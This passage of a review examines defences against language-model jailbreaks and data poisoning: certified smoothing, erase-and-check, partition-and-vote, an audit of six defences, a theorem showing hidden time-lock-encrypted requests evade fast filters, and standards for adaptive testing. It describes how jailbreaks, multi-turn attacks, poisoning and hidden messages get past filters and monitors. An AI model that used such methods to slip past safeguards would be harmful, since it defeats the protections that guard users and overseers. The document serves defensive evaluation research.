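α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For a 95% guarantee, this bound requires α to be at least 0.89 with ten copies and 0.62 with 100. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact formula for ten copies requires only about 0.70. Their own defence repairs each altered copy, for example by correcting its spelling or paraphrasing it, before the chatbot reads it. They calculate how much alteration is enough by assuming that the chance of a refusal rises at least in proportion to the amount of alteration. This is again an assumption about the attack, and a jailbreak that survives paraphrasing would violate it.

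Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, aim for a certificate more like those for images, with distance measured as the number of changed tokens. Their defence shows a model k randomly chosen tokens out of the n in the user's prompt, records whether it refuses, and repeats this many times to take a vote. If an attacker changes r tokens, the chance that a selection contains none of them is

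P₀ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

Selections without a changed token give the same result as before, so the attacker can affect at most a share 1 − P₀ of the votes. If p_A and p_B are the shares for the winning and losing answers, the result is safe when

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − P₀).

If the model receives only ten of a prompt's 100 tokens for each vote, even a unanimous result can certify robustness to at most six changed tokens, whereas a typical GCG suffix has 20.

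Cheng and colleagues' published algorithm uses a different condition, p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P₀, which is too lenient. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, the model sees one at a time, and each leads to a refusal. If an attacker changes two tokens, P₀ is 1/3, so the published condition certifies the refusal even though the attacker may now control two of the three votes and win. The certified radii are therefore unreliable. The reported fall in GCG's success rate on Llama-3, from 84.2% to 1.2%, doesn't depend on the condition, but it is a test result, not a proof.

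### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check, by Kumar and colleagues, has a sound guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack being fragile. It needs a safety filter that labels text as safe or harmful. The basic version deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens. It runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

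If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the remainders that erase-and-check tests is exactly the original request. Erase-and-check therefore detects attacked requests at least as often as the filter detects the same requests without a suffix. With Llama 2 as the filter, this certified detection rate was 92% on 520 requests from AdvBench. With DistilBERT, a small text classifier, it was 100% on 120 requests. Both rates hold for every suffix within the limit, fluent or not. Without erase-and-check, an optimised 12-token suffix made the DistilBERT filter miss every harmful request.

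For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check let through 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT. Each shortened prompt it checks is another chance for a false alarm, so the filter has to be very accurate on fragments of harmless text. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on such fragments.

The number of checks grows quickly if the added text can be anywhere in the prompt. For a prompt of 100 tokens and d = 20, the basic version checks 21 texts. Covering one added block at any position takes about 1,800 checks, and covering 20 scattered tokens takes more than 10²⁰. With DistilBERT, checking for two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt, and checking for six took 28 seconds. A faster version checks only a random sample of the remainders, but it has no certificate.

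An attacker who knows d can avoid the guarantee by adding d + 1 tokens. Rewording the request also avoids it, because deleting tokens then no longer recovers a request that the filter is known to recognise. The certified rates came from AdvBench's plainly worded requests, and DistilBERT's training data included other requests from AdvBench.

### The August 2026 audit

Pratap and colleagues tested six defences on jailbreaks that violate such assumptions. Their 100 prompts, mostly from public sources, used role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings to spread the harmful purpose through fluent text. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what should happen if each defence's assumption failed. They predicted that SmoothLLM's character changes would leave the attacks intact, so the attacks would succeed at least as often as without the defence, and that deleting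 more text in erase-and-check would make no difference.

The tests covered six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and produced 13,800 records. Another model labelled the answers, and three people checked a subset of the labels. The table gives attack success rates for single prompts, in per cent.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
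|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 28.0 | 62.5 | 52.0 |
| Phi-4 | 24.0 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 16.0 | 11.5 |

Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens in each copy of the prompt and has the model fill the gaps before voting. Semantic smoothing instead paraphrases, summarises or otherwise rewrites each copy before the vote. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses these rewrites because character changes reduced ordinary performance too much. Neither method has a certificate against jailbreaks. Both try to preserve the prompt's meaning, which in these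 attacks also preserves the jailbreak.

The results fit the predictions for SmoothLLM and erase-and-check. Deleting 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt gave the same average success rate, 13.2%. Neither theorem covers these prompts, so the results don't refute either one. They do show that a defence with a valid proof can give a developer almost no protection against jailbreaks that anyone can copy from the internet.

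The audit is less convincing about smaller effects. Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences sometimes make models less safe, and their main example is Phi-4, whose rate rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but the table contains 30 such comparisons, so one such result is unsurprising. Some of the other increases can't be effects of the defence, because a filter either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged, and so cannot make a model comply. DeepSeek-R1 went from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check, and Gemma 4 from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter. Randomness in the models' answers or a difference in the set-up must explain these increases.

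It is also unclear how the auditors ran erase-and-check. They report 91 successful jailbreaks in which every shortened version of the prompt was "unsafe". If that means the filter flagged those versions, the published procedure would have blocked all 91.

The auditors tested the sixth defence, a monitor that reads a conversation after each turn, against a different attack, which split a harmful request over four turns. The attack succeeded in 42.1% of 6,000 conversations. The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1% of the successful attacks and 15.1% of the other conversations, so its alarms did not help identify which attacks had worked. There was no matching test of undefended models, so it is unclear how much the monitor helped. The auditors also had to supply their own rule for combining evidence across turns, because the monitor's designers had not specified one.

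The whole comparison has two other limits. The prompts were not tuned to the defences, so an adaptive attacker might do considerably better. Four of the six models refused all 100 single prompts without any defence, so only Granite 4.1 and Phi-4 could show an improvement. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of defence, but models that refused all the single prompts were not reliably safe against longer attacks. Four-turn attacks succeeded 75.7% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, one of those four models.

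### Certificates against poisoning

An attack on training data can naturally be measured by the number of examples the attacker adds or removes. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses this measure to certify a classifier against poisoning. It divides the training set into separate parts, trains one sub-model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so a planted example cannot change which parts the others go to and can corrupt only one sub-model.

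The proof assumes that a single planted example gives the attacker full control of that sub-model's vote. Suppose 250 sub-models classify an image, with 160 votes for "cat", 60 for "dog" and the rest spread over other classes. Each vote that the attacker moves from "cat" to "dog" narrows the gap of 100 by two. After 49 planted examples, "cat" still wins by 111 to 109. A fiftieth would tie the vote, so the certificate covers 49 or 50 planted examples, depending on how the system breaks ties. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one example and adding another, possibly in a different part.

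This method is attack-agnostic in a strong sense because, unlike data sanitization, it doesn't have to recognise the planted examples, which can contain anything. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the method also covers attacks with a trigger, provided the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

The difficulty is that each sub-model learns from only a small part of the data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column shows how many examples an attacker can add or remove while half of all test images are still correctly classified and certified.

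| Images | Sub-models | Accuracy of one sub-model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

A model can learn to recognise handwritten digits from 50 or fewer examples, but photographs require more. With 250 sub-models on CIFAR-10, the correct class gets only about 88 votes on average, so a 160-to-60 split would be unusually decisive.

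*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each example in several sub-models, in a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the sub-models learn from as few examples as possible. Further progress would then have to come from sub-models that need less data rather than from better voting schemes.

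Levine and Feizi's second method assumes that the attacker can falsify labels but not tamper with images, so all the sub-models can share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images. With 1,000 sub-models on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.0%, and the certificate covered 392 false labels.

### The cost for language models

Splitting the training data among sub-models is hard to apply to large language models because they need enormous amounts of text. With k sub-models, a certificate can cover at most k/2 planted examples, even if the vote is unanimous. To certify against the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, a developer would need at least 500 sub-models, each trained on 0.2% of the text. Training them might not take more computation in total than training one model on all the text, but each would be much less capable, and all 500 would have to run for every answer.

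Voting is also harder when the sub-models generate text. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain that a certificate for one token applies only if the earlier tokens stay the same, so an attacker who changes an early token invalidates the certificates for later ones. The sub-models therefore have to vote on each token and wait for the result before continuing. Voting on whole phrases is faster, but the sub-models may word the same answer differently and split the vote.

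Many changes of wording are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also certify the weaker property that an attacker cannot make the system produce a particular harmful output. This gives larger certificates, but the developer has to specify which outputs to rule out, and the proof doesn't cover the same harmful advice worded differently.

One defence avoided most of the training by starting from an already trained model with about a billion weights and dividing only the fine-tuning data. It split 50,000 examples among 500 sub-models, 100 each, and chose the right software tool for a user's request 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system produce a different valid tool call.

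Running the sub-models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove the delay, but not the extra computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times as fast, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

Open-ended answers were harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker split a human preference dataset among 20 sub-models, which limits any certificate to about ten poisoned examples. The best voting method guaranteed that one poisoned example would leave about the first eight tokens of an answer unchanged. With nine poisoned examples, the guarantee covered about one token. In practice the vote gave more protection than the certificates guarantee. When a published attack poisoned 10% of the preferences, its highest success rate fell from 48.9% with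 a single model to 5.7% with the vote, though the attack was not designed to defeat a vote.

All these certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. The sub-models share one pre-trained model, so poison in its original training text could affect every vote.

### A theorem against general prompt filters

Proofs can also show what a defence cannot do. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

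One well-known candidate uses repeated squaring. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time:

r^(2ᵗ) mod n.

With r = 2, n = 33 and t = 5, the successive squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4, which is the solution. The puzzle's maker knows that 33 = 3 × 11, and can therefore replace the exponent 2⁵ = 32 with its remainder after division by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20, which is 12. Dividing 2¹² by 33 also leaves a remainder of 4. This saves little work here, but with a huge t and an n too large to factor, the solver has to do all t squarings while the maker still needs only a short calculation.

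In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to such a puzzle, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in ordinary-looking text. A language model uses random digits to choose its words. If two next words are equally likely, for instance, a 0 could select one and a 1 the other. The attacker replaces these digits with the puzzle and encrypted request, which also look random, so the text looks like an innocent prompt written by the same model. The target model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot detect the request.

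The theorem rules out a general method that could build a fast, reliable prompt filter for any model using only queries to that model. It doesn't show that a filter must fail on a particular chatbot. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their target model is contrived, since it has to look for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions inside them. They reply that in cryptography, weaknesses that once looked artificial have later led to real attacks. A more ordinary version of the problem occurs when a capable chatbot understands a coded or indirect request that its smaller filter does not. Experiments would have to measure how often this happens, because the theorem gives no success rate.

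Nor does the theorem conflict with the guarantee for erase-and-check, which covers only short additions to requests the filter already recognises.

Another result in the same paper is that even a filter with much more computing time can fail if the model shares a secret key with the attacker. This would matter if someone had deliberately built a backdoor into the model. Filters that check the model's answers can also fail, but only where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues agree that such a filter is easy to build for plainly dangerous answers.

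Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that developers cannot make a model safe with filters that lack access to its internals. The theorems support a warning against relying on such filters for every possible model, but Anthropic's bounties suggest that a filter can still make attacks on an existing chatbot much harder. The main theorem also doesn't cover filters that use as much computation as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a developer with a trustworthy filter that powerful could use it in place of the untrusted model, but a system trained to judge requests may be poor at answering them.

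## What evaluation standard should apply

Few defences come with a proof of robustness, so most claims that a defence works rest on failed attacks. An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the tester ran it badly, and much of the advice on testing is about telling these two cases apart.

### Checking that the attack works

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues start from a precise threat model and an attacker who knows how the defence works. They see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had included an unaware attacker in their 2017 re-test solely to show that some detectors failed even against that attacker. They later regretted not making this purpose clear and asked designers to stop citing the 2017 paper as a precedent.

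The guide then lists checks on the attack itself, one of which is to remove the limit on how far the attacker may change an image. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes, and its accuracy under attack is 62% when each number may change by 8 brightness steps out of 255, 60% at 32 steps and 58% at 128 (invented figures). At 128 steps, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey. The classifier can give only one answer to that picture, so its true robust accuracy is at most 10%. The attack therefore missed at least 48 images in every 100, and the 62% figure at the smaller limit should not be trusted either. The designers' tests of Defense-GAN and circuit breakers both showed this warning sign.

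A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one, a comparison RobustBench uses to check for gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues compare the two image by image, since an average can hide cases where only the black-box attack worked. Doubling the number of steps should not help the attack. If it does, the search had not finished, and few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. With a randomised defence, testers should first fix the random choices. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Testers should also try any new attack on a defence already known to be weak.

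Carlini and colleagues warn that their list is neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could satisfy every item, while adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not satisfy them all.

Carlini and colleagues also ask designers to release their code and the exact model they tested. In the 2018 re-test of nine defences, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-tested existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones, so making re-tests faster could matter a good deal.

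### Tuning the attack and checking the judge

A tester can pass all these checks with an attack suited to a different defence. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences and found that designers often reused an "adaptive" attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without changing it to fit their own. They recommend starting with a simple attack on the whole system, then finding the one or two components the defence relies on most. The attack's objective must also be consistent, meaning that a higher value always indicates a stronger attack. Otherwise, even a perfect search can end at an image that does not fool the model. They published their failed ideas as well as their successful ones, because earlier re-tests had shown only the final attack, which taught designers little about how to find one.

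Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AI agents have since written some successful ones, so that conclusion no longer holds in general. However, the agents still had to fit their attacks to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues drew similar lessons from their test of twelve language-model defences. They would not limit the attacker's computing power, and they would give human attackers full details of the defence. They advise designers to attack their own system by hand, since designers often know best where it is weak, and to give outsiders an easy way to send it prompts. They also warn against treating their automated attacks as the next target to beat.

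Tests on language models require someone to decide whether an answer is harmful, a problem that image tests don't have. Researchers usually leave this decision to another language model. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that such a judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and that an attack may fool both the judge and the defence. If a designer used the same judge as a filter, the defence would get a perfect score by definition, even if it let harmful answers through.

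Testers can measure an automated judge's errors by having people label a sample of answers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, did this for 600 attempted jailbreaks. Their judge counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

Those misses matter because Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak "universal" only if it works on more than 75% of the requests in some field, such as biology or cyberattacks. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 76% and barely qualify. In biology, where the judge missed 33% of successes, it would score 67% and not qualify. The real effect may be smaller, since much of the sample was balanced between apparent successes and failures and may not represent very strong attacks, but a finding of no universal jailbreaks is still weaker evidence than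 it sounds.

### Attacks held back from the designers

An attack-agnostic defence should work against attacks its designers never considered, so an obvious test is to hold some attacks back for evaluation. For defences that claim general robustness, Carlini and colleagues suggest simple attacks, such as rotating the image or adding random noise, and tell designers not to train on them.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, turned this idea into a score. For an attack A at six strengths ε₁ to ε₆, they calculate

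UAR(A) = 100 × Σ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σ ATA(A, εₖ),

where Acc is the classifier's accuracy under the attack and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training reaches when the developer knows the attack in advance. If the six accuracies add up to 210 and the six reference figures to 350, the score is 60. A score near 100 means that the classifier does about as well as one prepared for that attack, as OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) explains. Using several strengths matters because a defence can look good against a weak version of an attack and fail against a stronger one.

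The overall score is the average over six attacks. One warps the image, three add artificial fog, snow or a textured pattern, one alters the image in its compressed JPEG form, and one changes pixels within a limit on the sum of the changes. The table shows results for classifiers trained against an attack that can change each pixel value by up to a fixed amount.

| Training limit (brightness steps) | Ordinary accuracy | Score against the known type of attack | Average score against the six others |
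|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Raising the training limit from 4 to 16 steps improved robustness to the known attack but reduced robustness to the others, so a designer who looked only at the known attack would have chosen the wrong classifier.

A good score is not evidence that a defence survives adaptive attackers. The six attacks use the classifier's gradients to tailor each image to it, but none was designed against the particular defence being tested, so a defence that masks gradients could score well. The average also hides the worst case. The attacks have been public since 2019, so they stay "unforeseen" only if designers choose not to prepare for them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the score gives no guarantee against all conceivable attacks.

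Timm and colleagues' test for language models has the same limit, because none of its attacks changes in response to the model's answers. The researchers, who work at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, propose it as a "Minimal Standard" that any leading model should meet. They combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an expert. They left out adaptive methods because running them on every request would cost too much, and they state that passing doesn't guarantee security.

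Testing in mid-2026 found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that expert testers had found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The two tests are not strictly comparable because OpenAI may have changed its safeguards between them, but the likelier explanation for the different results is that a fixed collection of attacks misses what a determined expert can find.

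### Whether raising the attacker's cost counts

Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They accept that some security, such as encryption, depends on how much computation an attack requires, but they see a great difference between encryption that no existing computer could break and a filter that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day.

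UK AISI measures how much effort it takes to break a system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers have found weaknesses in every system they examined, but that of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. A test that recorded only whether a model was broken would rate the two as equal. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

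Cost is a reasonable measure for a defence whose designers claim only that it slows attackers down. If they claim that it stops every attack, one success refutes the claim, whatever the attack cost. Finding an attack can also cost much more than reusing it. Once someone has paid $58 for a jailbreak that works on most requests in a field, the next request costs little more than an ordinary query. The average cost of an attack is therefore a poor measure of how much protection remains after the first success.

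### Full knowledge and closed systems

A white-box test may seem too harsh for a commercial chatbot, since most attackers can't see its internals. Carlini and colleagues allow black-box threat models, provided the attacker is realistic and knows how the defence works, though not necessarily its weights.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by UK AISI and several collaborators, bases the test on the attackers the developer is worried about. Its hypothetical developer is worried about misuse by novices, so the testers must have at least the access and resources a novice would have. This standard is less demanding than a white-box test and fits the decision the developer has to make. But it depends on correctly predicting who will attack, and a skilled person can publish a jailbreak for novices to copy.

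White-box results are still useful for diagnosing weaknesses in closed systems. If an attack that uses the internals succeeds and one that uses only the outputs fails, the weakness is present and the protection comes from the difficulty of finding it. Designers should then claim only that the weakness is hard to find. Secrecy may add little protection, since the search attack usually got past MELON even without information about how it worked.

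### Speed of repair

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that the usual goal is unrealistic. They cite an earlier benchmark in which the best defence against unforeseen attacks kept only 3.3% accuracy under the most effective attack. Since people will keep inventing attacks, Dai and colleagues want designers to say how they will update a model after it fails, and they call this resilience.

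Suppose attackers discover a new type of attack at time t′. If L is the model's error rate under attack, M the model in use and K the set of attacks known to the attackers, a resilient defence satisfies

A defence should be evaluated on how well it handles known attacks, how well it withstands a new one, and whether it recovers after an update. Suppose a new attack appears at time t′. At that point, the model's loss should be at most δₖ on the attacks known before t′ and at most δᵤ on the set that includes the new attack. After the defender has had time Δt to update the model, its loss on that larger set should be at most δₖ.

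With δₖ = 20%, δᵤ = 60% and Δt = two days (invented figures), the model may fail on up to 60% of inputs when the new attack appears, but must cut that to 20% within two days. It must also stay accurate on ordinary inputs throughout. Because of the 60% limit, a defence that fails completely against new attacks doesn't meet the standard, however quickly it is repaired.

This standard suits a spam filter better than a safeguard against weapons. A few hours of extra spam do limited harm, but a developer can't take back dangerous instructions that a chatbot has already given, or repair copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. The defender also has to notice the attack, and in the full version of the problem its only evidence is the altered inputs, which are mixed in with all the others. Dai and colleagues suggest starting with an easier version in which the defender learns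 exactly what the new attack may change.

Speed of repair is worth reporting alongside the adaptive test, but not in place of it, because a promise to fix failures is hard to falsify before one occurs.

### Layers tested singly or together

Developers often combine a trained model with several filters. Suppose each of two filters misses 10% of attacks (again an invented figure). If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% get past both, and the second filter adds nothing. Testing each filter alone doesn't show which is true. An adaptive attacker makes this worse by searching for prompts that both filters miss.

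Carlini and colleagues want attacks to be tested against the complete system. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, mainly one at a time, but report that their attacks also got past combinations of filters. Timm and colleagues still recommend layers, including separate filters for the prompt, the model's reasoning and its answer. These views are compatible because layers can make an attack considerably harder without making the system secure.

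UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) describes a compromise for developers who find it impractical to test the whole system at once. They test the components separately and combine the results to estimate how much the safeguards slow attackers down. That estimate depends on how far the components share weaknesses, so developers still need to check it with at least some attacks on the whole system. Separate tests remain useful for finding out which components provide the protection, because an attacker needs to defeat only one filter if that filter provides nearly all of it.

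### Whether these standards fit language models

Rando and colleagues doubt that the methods developed for image classifiers carry over to language models. An image attack aimed to cause a wrong answer and could change each pixel value only by a fixed amount, such as 8 brightness steps. A jailbreaker may write anything, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. It is also unclear what counts as an attack, since a user who asks a chatbot to repeat a harmful text gets a harmful output but learns nothing new. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so later testers may be unable to repeat a result. Researchers failed to solve the simpler image problem in a decade, and Rando and colleagues fear another decade without meaningful progress.

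Some think the newer problem of defending against jailbreaks might be easier in principle than defending image classifiers, because a jailbreak defence only has to prevent certain behaviour, whereas a classifier has to give the right answer every time. Others think a complex system that usually works may be secure enough.

They propose separating two kinds of research. People who study real systems can usefully show that an attack causes clear harm, even if nobody can define harm exactly. People who want scientific understanding should choose narrow problems with precise rules. But a narrow problem can leave out the attacks that matter. Erase-and-check solves one such problem soundly, yet it did almost nothing against the copied jailbreaks in the August 2026 audit.

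In early 2025, Rando and colleagues argued that people still found better attacks than software did. That part of their argument is now dated because automated attackers have improved, but judging harm and setting limits are still problems.

### Official guidance and system cards

In the current edition of its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) says that researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it. It also says that a defence's value depends on how it handles both existing and unforeseen attacks. NIST recommends measuring accuracy and robustness together, but sets no pass mark. One defence is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. NIST expects testing to make some attacks too laborious or difficult for would-be attackers, but advises organisations not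 to rely on testing alone where the stakes are high.

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, who might attack them and what the developer assumes.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders collecting or reviewing some of it.
4. Plan regular re-tests.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

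This is also voluntary. Developers write their own requirements, so a developer could meet a weak requirement with good evidence. The later safety case links test results to risk. It reports a curve for each tester showing the effort needed to evade the safeguards, then uses the results to model how much real misuse the safeguards would deter.

Laboratories report their own tests in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic (2026) included new, harder safeguard tests in the card for Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that the card gives separate results for each setting and number of attempts. These show differences that a single figure would hide. Prompt injections never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. Against an agent that operated a computer through its screen, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without safeguards.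 By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success would be almost certain within 25 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others.

Later results look better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, and that bound applies only to the attackers Anthropic used. In another test of the same model, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts.

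OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by re-running jailbreaks found in earlier tests, which can show whether old weaknesses have come back, and by making new rounds of automated attacks, which can find new ones. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are useful for comparing the two models, but they don't measure the chance that a persistent attacker will eventually succeed. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both unsafe requests and unnecessary refusals. NIST recommends this kind of joint comparison.

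### A protocol for one claim

A hypothetical company sells a chatbot filter, a small language model that reads each message and blocks it if it looks harmful. The company says the filter stops "any" jailbreak because it wasn't trained on attack examples. The figures below are invented.

The testers first restate the claim as a set of attacks, so that experiments can refute it. The filter is meant to protect one named version of a chatbot against requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. The attacker writes text in any of ten languages, over at most ten turns, and may send 5,000 messages per request. He knows how the filter works but sees only the replies. The company claims that, within these limits, attackers get a detailed harmful answer to at most 1% of requests and the filter blocks at most 0.5% of harmless messages.

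Next, they list what has to be true for the filter to work and choose an attack for each assumption. Like the August 2026 auditors, they write down beforehand what they expect to see if the filter fails.

| Assumption | Attack |
|---|---|
| A harmful purpose shows in the wording | Fluent prompts that hide the purpose in a story or role |
| The filter understands whatever the chatbot understands | Indirect requests and less common languages |
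| One message is enough to judge | Requests spread over several turns |
| Refusals don't help the attacker | A search that learns from each refusal |
| The filter recognises every subject it is meant to cover | Requests on subjects missing from its training data |

Before trusting a failed search, the testers check that it can get harmful answers from the chatbot when the filter is off, and that it can easily find messages that pass the filter when the harmful goal is removed. They also give one team the filter's internals, and that team should do at least as well as the others. People then attack the complete system, and they are given a description of the filter and a reward for each success. An outside group adds attacks that the company has never seen. Two people label a sample of answers, including some that the automated judge marked as harmless.

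Suppose the testers use 300 requests. Without the filter, at least one attack works on 240 of them. With it, published jailbreaks work on 6, the automated search on 45 and people on 60. Some of these overlap, so at least one attack works on 84 requests in total. The success rate is therefore at least 28%, which refutes the claim of 1%. Testing only published jailbreaks would have given 2%. The filter still helps, since the rate without it was 80%.

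The report plots attackers' success rate against how much they spend. They succeed on 3% of requests after spending $10 per request and on 28% after spending $500. Finding the best jailbreak cost $900, but reusing it on another request costs ten cents. The filter blocks 0.4% of ordinary messages, which is within the company's limit, but it blocks 7% of questions from chemistry students. The report also lists what nobody tested: images, conversations longer than ten turns, and attackers who can retrain the chatbot.

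If every attack had failed, 300 requests would have been just enough to support an attack success rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and 100 would have supported only a rate below 3%. Either figure would apply only to similar requests and the attackers who took part. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the filter or the chatbot, because a new chatbot might be able to interpret a disguised request that the old one could not.
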